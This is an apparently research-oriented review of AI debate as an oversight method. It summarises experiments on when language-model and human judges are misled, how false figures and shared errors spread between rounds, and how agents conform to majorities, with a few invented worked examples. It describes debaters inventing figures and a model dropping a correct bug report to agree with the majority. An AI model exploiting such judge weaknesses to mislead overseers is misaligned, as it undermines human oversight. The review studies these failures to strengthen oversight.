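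When both programs were wrong, the judge was right 11 per cent of the time after a debate and 62 per cent after a consultancy. Across all the tasks, it accepted 90 per cent of wrong programs after a debate, 39 per cent after a consultancy and 30 per cent when it saw only the programs. Debate changed 21 per cent of the verdicts that the judge reached from the programs alone, while consultancy changed only 4.6 per cent. Of the changes after a debate, 76 per cent made the verdict worse, so reading the debate lowered the judge's accuracy by at least about 11 percentage points.

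Their explanation is that the judge sees two confident opponents answering each other's objections and concludes that one of them must be right. That conclusion would have been safe in the story debates, where one debater always had the right answer. Here both debaters could be wrong. Copies of one model may misunderstand a task in the same way, and then neither can point out the mistake.

Elasky and Nakasako also mention preliminary data suggesting instead that their judges were biased towards accepting both answers. A judge who reasons that one debater must be right should accept exactly one program, whereas a judge with this bias would accept both. Counting how often judges accepted one program and how often they accepted both when both were wrong would help show which explanation is better.

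Faulty tasks may account for part of the 90 per cent. Elasky and Nakasako found 171 tasks with broken tests and 208 with ambiguous instructions in the original collection of 1,140, and they repaired the collection before running these experiments. Elasky and colleagues, in a later paper with Goyal, write that gaps remained between what the instructions asked for and what the tests checked. They argue that such gaps hurt debate more than consultancy, because only a debate rewards a critic for finding them. Suppose the instructions ask for a sorted list of names and the tests also require a particular order for people with the same name. Two programs could follow the instructions and still fail the tests. If the debate convinces the judge that both follow the instructions, the judge will accept them, and the software will count two false positives.

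Elasky and colleagues therefore reviewed every task again for the later study. They attribute the 30 per cent figure to a consultancy with opening statements only, but Elasky and Nakasako describe a judge who saw no arguments, so the baseline is also less certain. The result may not extend to other judges. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report gains from debate in three pairings with more capable judges.

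*AI Debate for Defeasible Reasoning* (2025), which describes one person's four-week project for a course on AI safety, reports a more extreme figure. The project used BoardgameQA, a set of logic puzzles that ask whether a statement is proved, disproved or unknown when some rules override others. In one test, the two debaters argued for the two wrong labels. The judges, which included both weaker and stronger models, were right 0 per cent of the time.

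This would be alarming if the judges could have chosen the third label, but it is unclear whether they could. The models had all three labels when they answered without a debate. However, the sample verdicts from the project's ordinary debates end in "Answer: A" or "Answer: B", the positions of the two debaters. A judge with only those two choices would have scored zero even if it had recognized that both arguments were wrong. But the project's ideas for future work include replacing a forced choice among three labels, which suggests that judges may have had all three.

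The 0 per cent score suggests that the judges had to choose between two labels. Answering alone, the judge models got between 46 and 69 per cent of the puzzles right, so they should have named the third label correctly at least occasionally if they had been free to choose it. The score is therefore poor evidence that judges are easily misled, though it does show how a forced choice can guarantee an error.

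### Letting the judge reject both answers or decide neither way

Letting the judge reject both debaters can help when one of them has stopped arguing, but it helps less when neither makes the decisive argument. Elasky and Nakasako's judge always had this option but rarely used it after debates in which both programs were wrong.

Telling the judge to be more suspicious could make it reject correct answers. Suppose both answers are wrong in 10 of 100 debates. A judge that rejects both in 62 per cent of those cases, instead of 11 per cent, gets about five more verdicts right. If it also rejects correct answers in six of the other 90 debates, it is slightly less accurate overall. It might still be the better judge for training, where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a correct one. In Elasky and Nakasako's experiment, both programs were correct in 82 per cent of the rounds,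 so overall accuracy is a poor measure of how the judge handled rounds in which both were wrong.

If a question has only a few possible answers, experimenters can assign a debater to each one, which ensures that someone argues for the correct answer. The BoardgameQA project proposes this for its three labels. It also raises the question of whether a judge could handle three arguments at once, but did not test it. This approach does not work for tasks like programming, which have no short list of possible answers.

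A verdict of "undecided" makes a weaker claim than "both wrong", because the judge only has to recognise that neither debater has proved its case, without finding an error in either answer. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) includes such verdicts, called "graceful failures", in a research plan from Anthropic and New York University. They are meant for obfuscated arguments, which are so long or tangled that an opponent cannot locate the flaw even if it suspects one. A judge who had to choose might side with the tangled argument because nobody had refuted it.

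The experiments in the update did not test this idea. Each debater wrote one argument without seeing the other's, so there were no replies, and the judge had to pick answer A or answer B.

Michael and colleagues asked judges for probabilities, hoping for a similar benefit. If a debate becomes too complicated to follow, the judge can at least avoid being confidently wrong by staying near 50 per cent. Their judges were fairly well calibrated below 90 per cent but overconfident above it. When judges reported at least 95 per cent confidence after a debate between people, they were right 88 per cent of the time.

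Leaving debates undecided when the judge's confidence is low could discard many correct verdicts. In the debates that Khan and colleagues ran without questions from the judge, overall accuracy was 88 per cent. Setting aside every verdict with a confidence below 75 per cent left 65 per cent of the questions and raised accuracy on those to 94 per cent. In 100 such debates, this rule would set aside about 35 verdicts, 27 of them right and eight wrong, and leave four wrong verdicts among the other 65. Losing that many correct verdicts may be acceptable if errors do serious harm.

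One of the two answers was always right in those debates, so the figures may be too optimistic for debates in which both are wrong. If two confident opponents convince the judge that one of them must be right, the judge may report high confidence and the rule will keep the verdict. Such a rule is also less suited to language models as judges than to people. In tests by Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict when they swapped the positions of the two answers, and was more than 98 per cent confident both times.

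### Adding rounds or improving the debaters

In Kovařík and Carey's model, a debate with enough rounds always reaches the truth, because each debater knows the relevant facts and can eventually reveal them all. Khan and colleagues tried up to six rounds with GPT-4-Turbo as the debaters and found no such improvement. As a judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate after the second round, while GPT-4-Turbo stayed as accurate as before. Language-model judges did best after only one or two rounds.

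One reason may be that real debaters do not use extra turns to reveal new facts. A debater that repeats an old quotation in round four gives the judge more to read but no new evidence. If the debaters at the clinic never look inside the refrigerator, three more rounds about attendance will not reveal the 500 stored doses. Strict word limits can also force a critic to leave out an objection, but removing the limit does not help a critic that never thought of it.

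Khan and colleagues offer a different explanation, that the debater with the wrong answer becomes more persuasive as the debate goes on. This is hard to reconcile with their own scores for individual arguments. GPT-4-Turbo, standing in for the judge, rated drafts for the wrong answer as less convincing in later rounds and drafts for the right answer as more convincing. A simpler explanation is that weaker judges lose track of long debates.

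People may benefit more from extra rounds than language models do. Of 16 judges who answered a survey by Khan and colleagues, 44 per cent said more than three rounds would be useful, and none said they usually decided after the first round. But Khan and colleagues did not measure whether longer debates made people more accurate.

Better debaters address missing evidence more directly. Khan and colleagues found that stronger debaters quoted more and longer genuine passages from the story. People judged less accurately when the debaters were the weaker Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5 models than when they were GPT-4-Turbo. Michael and colleagues saw a difference in the same direction, with judges right 84 per cent of the time for human debaters and 78 per cent for GPT-4, but it was not statistically significant. In all these debates, the text contained evidence for the correct answer that a better debater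 could find.

Elasky and Nakasako tried to improve debaters' speeches by having each debater write four versions of every speech and using software to keep the one with the highest score. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, the judge's accuracy in debates between a proposer and a critic rose from 72.6 to 80.1 per cent. Accuracy in the matching consultancy, where nobody criticised the proposer, fell from 78.0 to 75.0 per cent. Accuracy in the debates rose because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers, with its false-positive rate falling by 14.7 percentage points.

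The same method did not help debate on the programming tasks. In the version with one proposer and one critic, it favoured consultancy by about two percentage points. Elasky and Nakasako think debate could contribute more on the puzzles because they were harder and produced more real disagreement. Choosing better speeches also does not change the answers, so when both answers are wrong, even the best speeches can only persuade the judge to reject them.

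## How an unchecked number can decide the verdict

Sometimes the decisive fact does come up in the debate, but as a number that nobody has checked. In the last version of the clinic example, the opponent never questioned the false figure for the refrigerator's capacity because it already had an argument that worked with it.

### How a false figure becomes common ground

The following example is invented. A company has to choose a heating system for a building that it has leased for ten years. Plan A costs $100,000 to install and $10,000 a year to run. Plan B costs $40,000 to install, and nobody has verified its yearly running cost. If that cost is c dollars, the totals over ten years are

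Plan A: 100,000 + 10 × 10,000 = 200,000

Plan B: 40,000 + 10c.

Plan A is cheaper only if Plan B costs more than $16,000 a year to run. B actually costs $15,000 a year to run, which brings its total cost to $190,000, so the company should choose B.

In round one, the debater for A writes that B costs $17,000 a year to run, which brings B's total to $210,000. The $17,000 figure may come from an outdated price list, or the model may have made it up.

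Instead of asking for the source, the debater for B argues in round two that the company might move out after eight years. B would then cost $176,000 at $17,000 a year, and A would cost $180,000. This reply makes B look cheaper without disputing the running cost, but the debater for B has now used the false figure itself.

In round three, the debater for A quotes the lease, which doesn't allow the company to leave early, and adds that both sides put B's running cost at $17,000. The judge correctly decides the only point in dispute, that ten years is the right period, then compares $200,000 for A with $210,000 for B and chooses A. At its true running cost, B would have been cheaper over either period, so the company pays $10,000 more than it needed to.

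A judge has some reason to trust a figure that both debaters use, because the one it hurts would gain by showing that it is false. But if debaters accept most false figures too, their agreement is weak evidence that the figure is correct.

The judge can at least work out which number matters most. If B's running cost were 6 per cent lower than claimed, the two plans would cost the same. Each of the other four numbers would have to be off by 10 per cent or more to have that effect, so a judge with time to verify only one should check B's running cost.

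### Evidence that early claims stick

A limited search found no published transcript of a judged debate in which an unchecked figure demonstrably decided the verdict. The closest cases are two consensus debates printed in full in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Both debates used ChatEval, in which copies of one language model take different roles and discuss which of two answers is better. The roles here were a critic called Alice, a psychologist called Bob and a scientist called Carol.

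One question was about tektites, glassy objects that form when a meteorite impact melts rock. The better answer linked some tektites to the Chicxulub impact in Mexico. Alice spoke first and wrongly said there was no scientific evidence for this link. Bob and Carol agreed, all three repeated their view in the second round, and the worse answer won. Alice also rejected a date of 0.8 million years for another group of tektites while giving the correct range as 0.75 to 0.8 million years, which includes the rejected date. Bob and Carol could have spotted this contradiction without an outside source, but neither did.

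In the other case, the answers described how well old computers ran video games. Alice claimed, without giving a source, that even high-end hardware from 2010 ran the game Crysis at only 20 to 30 frames per second. Carol then wrote that the higher numbers in one answer contradicted "known benchmarks". In the second round, Alice said the figure came from real benchmark data and Carol referred to published data from the period, but nobody named a test. Feng and colleagues do not say which answer was better, so we can't tell whether the unsourced figures led to a wrong verdict.

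Feng and colleagues attribute the tektite error partly to anchoring, in which later speakers build on the first claim instead of reconsidering it. But all three speakers were copies of one model, so Bob and Carol may have held the same false belief before Alice wrote anything. Asking each copy for its opinion privately before the debate would distinguish between the two explanations.

Feng and colleagues' wider results also suggest that the first speaker's influence is only part of the problem. They measured how often judges gave inconsistent preferences when the two answers swapped places. With the small model Qwen3-4B, the rate on easier comparisons rose from 13 per cent for a single judge to 33 per cent for a ChatEval discussion. Discussions were still less consistent than a single judge when the speakers wrote simultaneously, which should have weakened any advantage of going first. But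 with a larger model, Qwen3-30B, discussion reduced the rate on harder comparisons from 65 to 52 per cent.

Speaking order affects some consensus debates. In *When Order Matters* (2026), one strong model and two weaker ones spoke in turn, and the majority answer won. The strong model had more influence and the group was more accurate when the strong model spoke first than when it spoke last. *Beyond Inefficiency* (2026) also reports that the first debater had an advantage, whichever side it argued, and cites earlier evidence that the first price offered in a negotiation anchors language models. However, Carro and colleagues cite evidence that sequential turns can favour the second speaker, so which speaker benefits may depend on the protocol.

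Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested anchoring on human judges. They had language models write debates about detective stories with known culprits, then rewrote one side's speeches using one of four rhetorical techniques. The anchoring version changed where a debater returned to facts it had introduced earlier. Each of 369 participants judged one debate. Anchoring moved verdicts 9.2 percentage points towards the side that used it, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −2.4 to 20.4, so the shift could be due to chance. Across all four techniques, the shift was 8.6 points and statistically significant.

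These estimates may be too high for ordinary debates, because Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six language-model judges in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. They also forbade the debaters to invent facts, so the study tests how people respond to the arrangement of true facts. A false number might affect them more or less strongly.

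To show that a figure decided a verdict, researchers would need to know its true value, correct the figure throughout the transcript and give the same judge both versions. Elasky and colleagues publish some of their debates with the prompts and the judge's full input, which would make such a test possible.

### Right verdicts from false figures

Now suppose B's true running cost is $16,500 a year, but the debater for A claims it is $20,000. The table compares this case with the original example. A negative saving means A is more expensive.

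| True yearly cost of B | Claimed yearly cost of B | True saving from choosing A | Claimed saving from choosing A | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | $17,000 | −$10,000 | $10,000 | A (wrong) |
| $16,500 | $20,000 | $5,000 | $40,000 | A (right) |

The second debater exaggerates more than the first, but the verdict is right because the true and claimed costs are both above $16,000. The judge believes that A will save eight times as much as it really will, yet the debate still counts as a success in an accuracy score. If 30 of 100 debates contain a false figure, and the verdict is wrong in ten of those and right in all the others, the reported accuracy is 90 per cent, although only 70 per cent of the verdicts are based on true figures.

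The false figure can still lead to a wrong decision later. Suppose the company records the $20,000 and reuses it for a similar building with an eight-year lease. Plan A would cost $180,000. Plan B would seem to cost $200,000 but would really cost $172,000, so the company would wrongly choose Plan A. Training that rewards only the final answer, as in the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, would not discourage such a figure.

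One response is to score the reasoning separately from the answer. *The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing how confident the model was in each word it wrote, how another model rates the reasoning, and whether the final answer is correct. In each debate, a Constructor makes a case, an Auditor looks for errors in it, and a Synthesizer gives the answer. The rating model scores each argument from 1 to 3 for following instructions, justification and use of evidence. If it finds a critical failure, such as invented evidence or a major contradiction, the total becomes zero.

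They observe that a model can reach a correct answer through flawed reasoning, or a wrong answer after a thoughtful argument, but they have not yet measured how often either happens. So far they report results only for essay scoring, where they compare confidence with ratings of the reasoning. They still plan to compare confidence with final accuracy and to run tests on mathematics and factual questions.

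The essay results show that a model's confidence is a weak guide to the quality of its reasoning, particularly for the Auditor. The average correlation between confidence and rated quality was 0.335 for the Constructor and 0.177 for the Auditor. Given one argument with a critical failure and one without, a measure based on confidence would identify the one with the failure 80 per cent of the time for the Constructor but only 63 per cent for the Auditor. These figures are probably too high, because Keramati and colleagues tried several measures of confidence and reported the best result for each comparison.

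A separate score for reasoning may not catch a false number either. The rating model judges whether an argument refers to specific information, including numerical values. An invented running cost of $20,000 looks specific, so the model would mark it down only if it recognised the figure as invented.

### How the risk grows with the number of premises

If an argument rests on n premises and each is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are right is

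pⁿ.

The heating example has five premises: two installation costs, two running costs and the length of the lease. If each is right with probability 0.9, all five are right with probability 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. For an argument with 20 premises, the probability falls to 12 per cent. If each of the 20 were right with probability 0.99, it would be 82 per cent.

These are the chances that every premise is right. The chance that the verdict is right is higher, because a judge who reasons correctly will always reach the right verdict from true premises and may also reach it from a false one, as the second row of the table shows.

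Checking improves the odds. If a check catches and corrects a share k of the false premises and never changes a true one, the formula becomes

[p + (1 − p)k]ⁿ.

A check that catches half the errors makes each premise in the heating example 95 per cent reliable, and the chance that all five are right rises from 59 to 77 per cent. But a real check can also replace a true premise with a false one. If it does this to a share f of the true premises, the chance is

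[p(1 − f) + (1 − p)k]ⁿ.

If f is 5 per cent, the chance that all five are right drops back to 61 per cent, so the check is barely worth having. Even a low rate of false alarms introduces almost as many errors as the check removes, because true premises outnumber false ones nine to one here.

A judge may also be able to check only some of the premises. In *limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, the judge could ask another model a limited number of questions about the debaters' claims. If the judge in the heating example can verify one premise with certainty, the chance that all five are right rises to 0.9⁴, or 66 per cent, assuming the other four are as reliable as before. But a dishonest debater who can guess which claim the judge will check could put its false figure in another one.

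### Errors that models share

The formulas assume that errors are independent, which they often aren't. When the premises come from one source, the simple formula can be too pessimistic. If all five heating figures come from the same brochure and are either all right or all wrong, the chance that all are right is 90 per cent instead of 59.

But a check is less useful when the checker shares the debater's errors. Suppose a checker would normally catch half of a debater's errors, but it shares 60 per cent of the debater's false beliefs and never questions those. It then catches only 20 per cent of the errors, and the chance that all five premises are right falls from 77 to 66 per cent. A second debater likewise won't catch the false figure if it believes it too.

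Language models are likely to share false beliefs because developers train them on much of the same text. If many websites repeat an outdated running cost, models from different companies may all learn it. The overlap should be greatest between two copies of one model, the usual opponents in debate experiments.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures the overlap by counting how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Models agreed on the wrong option substantially more often when they came from the same developer or used the same base architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors. Using another company's model instead of a copy may therefore help, but two very capable models could still miss the same mistakes.

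*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions, and suggests overlapping training data as one explanation. These correlations are hard to interpret because each error is a model's forecast minus the actual outcome. The outcome is the same for all three models, so their errors would be correlated even if their forecasts were unrelated. If half the events happened and the models gave random forecasts with a standard deviation of 0.25, the correlation between their errors would be 0.80.

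Errors can also cluster within one model. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of benchmark questions that a model tends to get right or wrong together. Ali detected none when the model's answers were independent draws, but did find groups when all the questions shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. A debater's premises share a prompt and a transcript, so it is questionable to assume they are independent, although Ali did not test debates.

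### Filtering out wrong messages

The formulas so far treat the premises as fixed, but in a debate an error in one message can cause errors in the next. *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking* (Tian, Feng and colleagues, 2026) models this for consensus debate. In the paper's example from MATH, a collection of competition problems, one agent has the right answer in round one, reads another agent's wrong solution, and switches to a wrong answer in round two.

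In their model, an agent that reads N wrong messages from the previous round gives a correct answer with probability

e^(−aN),

where a is a positive constant, and a larger a means that wrong messages mislead the agent more easily. This formula is an assumption, chosen for its simple behaviour and not derived from data. With a = 0.5 and three agents, it gives the following results.

| Wrong messages in round one | Chance that a given agent is right in round two | Chance that the majority is right in round two |
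|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 61% | 66% |
| 2 | 37% | 31% |
| 3 | 22% | 13% |

If each agent has a 70 per cent chance of being right in round one, an immediate vote gives the correct answer 78 per cent of the time. Under the model, a second round lowers this to 69 per cent. With a = 0.2, the second round would raise it to 90 per cent, so using the model to predict whether debate helps requires measuring a.

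The formula also omits factors that should matter. Under the formula, an agent that reads no wrong messages is always right, however hard the question, and one wrong message does as much harm among nine right ones as among two. The formula also doesn't include whether the wrong messages agree, although three agents who all give the same false running cost would probably be more persuasive than three who give different false costs.

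The proposed remedy, memory masking, removes suspect messages before each new round. In one version, the model labels every message from the previous round as right, wrong or uncertain, then discards those labeled wrong and, depending on a setting, those labeled uncertain. The other version keeps only the message with the lowest perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a piece of text is according to the model. Because all the agents are copies of one model, they can share a single set of labels, but then any mistake in the labels affects all of them.

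Tian and colleagues tested both versions with four models on five sets of questions, using three agents and two rounds. Their best result came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH, where the perplexity version raised accuracy from 71.2 to 80.2 per cent. But on the same problems it lowered the accuracy of QwQ-32B, a stronger model, from 79.2 to 75.0 per cent. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, both versions lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 91.8 to 89.0 per cent. Many of the other differences were smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

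Masking also improved two results on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, by 6.6 percentage points each. Each AIME set has only 30 questions, so each gain is just two more correct answers. The models identified incorrect messages fairly well on easier problems but seldom on AIME, so the filter is least reliable on the questions where agents make the most mistakes.

Skipping the debate often worked as well or better. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 82.0 per cent by answering each problem six times independently and taking the most common answer, slightly more than masking achieved in its best case. Voting also used fewer tokens than masking in that test. Having the model label the messages usually used around 30 per cent more tokens than ordinary debate, while the perplexity version used around 30 per cent fewer because the agents had less to read.

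Both versions would probably miss the false running cost in the heating example. A model that believes the figure would label the messages containing it as right, and a plausible figure in a fluent sentence might not have high perplexity. By round three, both debaters had used the $17,000 figure, so even a filter that recognised the error would have to discard both sides' arguments or correct the number.

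## What experiments show about errors spreading between rounds

The memory-masking model assumes a rate at which wrong messages mislead agents. Other researchers have measured how wrong messages affect agents, mostly in consensus debates, by recording every agent's answer after each round.

Comparing accuracy before and after a debate can miss most of the changes in between. In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, Li, Liu and Yuen (2026) had three copies of GLM-4.6 debate 200 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The majority was right on 152 questions before the debate and 151 after it. Six majorities changed from right to wrong, which the paper calls collapses, and five changed from wrong to right, which it calls corrections.

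### How groups lose right answers

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had ten copies of a small model answer each problem separately. In two further rounds, each copy read the other nine copies' answers, shortened reasoning and stated confidence, and could then change its own answer. The most common answer after round three became the group's answer. The problems came from GSM-Hard, which contains school mathematics problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard, the researchers' own selection of difficult MMLU subjects such as college physics and formal logic.

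The experiment compared debate with two other procedures. In self-correction, the ten copies of the model went through the same rounds and vote, but each saw only its own previous answer. In the other procedure, the copies read reasoning about unrelated problems.

| Model and task | One attempt | Debate | Self-correction | Unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 25.6% | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
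| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard | 24.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Hard | 19.7% | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 57.3% | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU-Hard | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Hard | 46.0% | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% |

Debate and both alternatives each more than doubled Qwen's accuracy on GSM-Hard. Debate did not beat self-correction in any of the six rows, and it used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. The Llama differences could be due to chance.

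In the Qwen groups, most of the gap between debate and self-correction opened in round two, when copies working alone found right answers to more GSM-Hard problems than debating copies did. In the debates, at least one copy was right on 39.7 per cent of problems in round one, 66.3 per cent in round two and 64.5 per cent in round three. With self-correction, the share rose from the same 39.7 per cent to 70.3 per cent. The debates lost some right answers in the last round, but their share fell by only 1.8 points.

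Ministral's losses on GSM-Hard look much worse. Bertalanič and Fortuna ran 100 problems three times each. In 100 of those 300 runs, self-correction reached the right answer and debate did not, while the reverse happened in only 17. In 96 of those 100 runs, at least one copy was right in round one, and on average nearly five of the ten were. That rate overstates how often debate loses a right answer, because it covers only runs that self-correction solved, and self-correction usually solves problems that some copies get right at the start. Among all 238 runs that debate got wrong, about half had at least one copy that was right in round one.

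Conformity does not explain these losses well. By the last round, a Ministral copy with the right answer abandoned it 70 per cent of the time, but the copies also agreed with one another less after debate than after self-correction. Many copies may have run out of space before giving their answer. On GSM-Hard, each response was limited to 350 tokens, with the answer placed after the reasoning, and responses in the last round of debate averaged about 338 tokens, going by the reported token counts. In a trial on MMLU-Hard with the same limit, 82.2 per cent of Ministral's responses were unusable. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, debate came within about three points of self-correction. Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute much of Ministral's apparent decline to the limit.

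Qwen's results on MMLU-Hard are a better example of conformity. After three rounds of debate, an average of 90.1 per cent of the copies agreed on an answer, compared with 81.7 per cent after self-correction, yet the group was right less often. At least one copy still had the right answer on 74.3 per cent of questions, but it won the vote on only 60.7 per cent. The copies conformed nearly as much when each read two other copies' answers instead of nine.

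### How much agreement comes from other agents

Agents may also come to agree because each one reconsiders its answer. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026) separated this effect from that of reading others' views. Seven models from different providers judged whether each of 600 pieces of code was correct, and a full set of tests supplied the right answers. The models first voted independently. In each of three further rounds, every model read the other six verdicts, with up to 400 characters of reasoning for each.

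Of the 291 pieces of code with readable verdicts in every round, 39.5 per cent had unanimous verdicts before the debate, 95.2 per cent after one round and 99.3 per cent after three. Accuracy barely changed, rising from 91.8 to 92.4 per cent. Shu then repeated the first debate round with different information. The table gives the results for the 280 pieces of code that had readable verdicts in every version.

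| What the models saw before voting again | Unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|
| First vote, before any second look | 43.2% |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78.2% |
| Only a request to look again carefully | 83.6% |
| The other models' real verdicts, without reasons | 89.6% |
| The other models' real verdicts and reasons | 93.9% |

Asking the models to look again, without any contact between them, produced about four fifths of the increase. Showing them the others' reasons as well as their verdicts added only 4.3 percentage points compared with showing the verdicts alone.

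Other agents had more influence on which way a model changed. In the real debates, 96.3 per cent of changed verdicts moved towards the majority the model had just seen. One model correctly found a bug, then withdrew its objection because "the majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation". When models were shown random verdicts instead, 89.5 per cent of changes still went towards the displayed majority. That figure probably overstates conformity, because 82 per cent of the random verdicts were "correct" and so was most of the code. A model that changed its mind for good reasons would often have matched the random majority anyway.

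The debates in this experiment did little to spread errors to new cases, but they removed the disagreement that could have revealed existing errors. Before debate, the majority verdict was wrong on 24 pieces of code, and at least one model gave a different verdict on 16 of them. After three rounds, the majority was wrong on 22, and all 22 verdicts were unanimous, so someone who checked only the disputed verdicts would have missed every error.

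Shu also tested an outside check by replacing one model's vote with the result of running a fifth of the tests. A single vote can change the outcome only when the panel is split four to three. Replacing each model's vote in turn gave 2,037 cases. Before debate, the substitution corrected the verdict in eight of them, and after debate it changed no verdicts. The eight cases involved only two pieces of code, so the check had few chances to help even before debate.

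### Unreadable responses

Shu excluded a piece of code from all later rounds if any model's response lacked a readable verdict. This rule removed 277 of the 600 pieces in the first debate round. In the first vote, the panel had split four to three on 31.1 per cent of the removed pieces, compared with 3.7 per cent of those that remained. Contested cases did produce more lost messages here, as was supposed in an earlier example.

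Losing contested cases makes a simple before-and-after comparison misleading. Unanimity was 25.0 per cent for all 600 pieces of code before debate and 93.8 per cent for the survivors after one round, but about 13 points of that increase came from losing contested cases. Accuracy has the same problem, because the first vote was right on 82.2 per cent of all the code and 92.0 per cent of the code that later survived. Comparing the whole set before debate with the survivors afterwards would wrongly credit debate with an improvement of about ten points.

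The model Doubao-Seed-1.6 contributed to 256 of the 277 exclusions. When Shu recalculated the results without its votes, unanimity among the other six models still rose from 55.4 to 95.3 per cent after one round. This shows that changes in Doubao's votes did not create the pattern. But the recalculation covers 298 pieces of code, only seven more than the main analysis, so most of the contested cases are still missing.

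### What happens when some agents receive false information

The models in these experiments made the errors themselves, whereas *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) tested planted errors. Three copies of a model discussed a question after zero to three of them had read a short false passage pointing to a wrong answer. Nobody told them that the passage might be unreliable or asked them to deceive the others. They could vote after the third turn, and a tie extended the discussion to at most five turns.

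Becker and colleagues tested Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B on questions about common sense (WinoGrande), morality (ETHICS) and facts that take several steps to find (Complex Web Questions). For comparison, they had three copies of a model answer separately and vote, with as many copies having read the passage as in the debates. They needed this comparison because two agents that haven't read the passage can outvote one misinformed by it, even without discussion.

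When one of the three agents had read the misleading passage, debate was never significantly better than the separate vote, and on ETHICS it was 7 to 12 points worse for all three models. When two or three agents had read the passage, debate beat the separate vote by up to 24 points for GLM and GPT-OSS. Llama benefited less consistently and did worse with debate on WinoGrande. Debate can help even when all three agents have read the passage, because the passage does not mislead every agent. But in that case, the agents still scored 16 to 45 points lower after debating than a single agent that had not read it.

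The misinformed agent was not especially persuasive. When uninformed agents disagreed with it, they adopted its answer no more often than they adopted the answer of another uninformed agent they disagreed with. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because that other agent usually had the right answer. The misinformed agent still caused more switches overall because it disagreed with others much more often.

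The misinformed agent's position in the speaking order also mattered. Agents that disagreed with it adopted its answer in 24 to 62 per cent of cases when it spoke last, but in at most 17 per cent when it spoke first. This seems to contradict the idea that early claims persist, but when the misinformed agent spoke first, agents speaking later in the same turn may have switched before Becker and colleagues began counting, which would leave only the less persuadable ones to be counted.

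True information often spread better than false information. On WinoGrande, giving one agent a true passage produced 48 to 81 per cent of the improvement from giving it to all three agents, while giving one agent a false passage caused 25 to 28 per cent of the damage from giving it to all three. The difference was smaller on the factual questions, where it did not appear with GLM.

Becker and colleagues then added one sentence to the prompt, warning that the extra information might be unreliable. When all three agents had read a false passage, the warning raised accuracy in eight of the nine combinations of model and task, by up to 18 points under voting. When only one agent had read a false passage, it helped mainly on WinoGrande. When the passage was true or absent, accuracy changed by −6 to +3 points. None of these changes was statistically significant, but the samples were too small to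 rule out a loss of a few points.

A verifier that listed unsupported claims before the vote changed between 2 and 25 per cent of final answers but did not raise accuracy for any model or task. It lowered accuracy on ETHICS by 7 points for Llama and 8 for GLM. Becker and colleagues suggest that the list came too late, after the agents had stated their solutions. The list may also have cast doubt on true claims, since the two uninformed agents had no passage to cite. The researchers tested the verifier only with one misinformed agent.

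These experiments used only passages that GPT-OSS and GLM, two of the three models tested, had both judged misleading. On the common-sense and moral questions, these passages reduced a single agent's accuracy three to seven times as much as the other passages did, so ordinary false information would probably cause less harm.

### When debate corrects more errors than it causes

Li and colleagues made the largest count of both kinds of change, using three-round debates between three agents on MMLU-Pro. They recorded 253 collapses in 6,925 debates. For 6,525 of those debates, they also calculated the result if the group had kept its first vote.

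| Model | Debates | Collapses | Corrections | Net corrections per 100 debates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,003 | 86 | 98 | 0.6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 2,161 | 112 | 174 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2,161 | 50 | 461 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 200 | 3 | 71 | 34.0 |

Keeping the first vote would have prevented 251 collapses but lost 804 corrections. More than half of those corrections came from Qwen3-4B, so the total is a poor guide to other models. Llama had about equal numbers of collapses and corrections.

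Stopping only the risky debates is difficult, because early changes of mind can lead to collapses or corrections. Li and colleagues tried restoring the first vote whenever the majority changed in round one. In a separate set of 1,255 debates, this prevented 74 collapses and lost 56 corrections. All the gain came from models that collapsed often. For the other models, the rule prevented no collapses and lost seven corrections.

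They also give a rough estimate of how often a right majority should collapse. Suppose all three agents start with the right answer and each independently abandons it with probability a. The right majority disappears if two or three of them do so, which has the probability

3a²(1 − a) + a³ = 3a² − 2a³.

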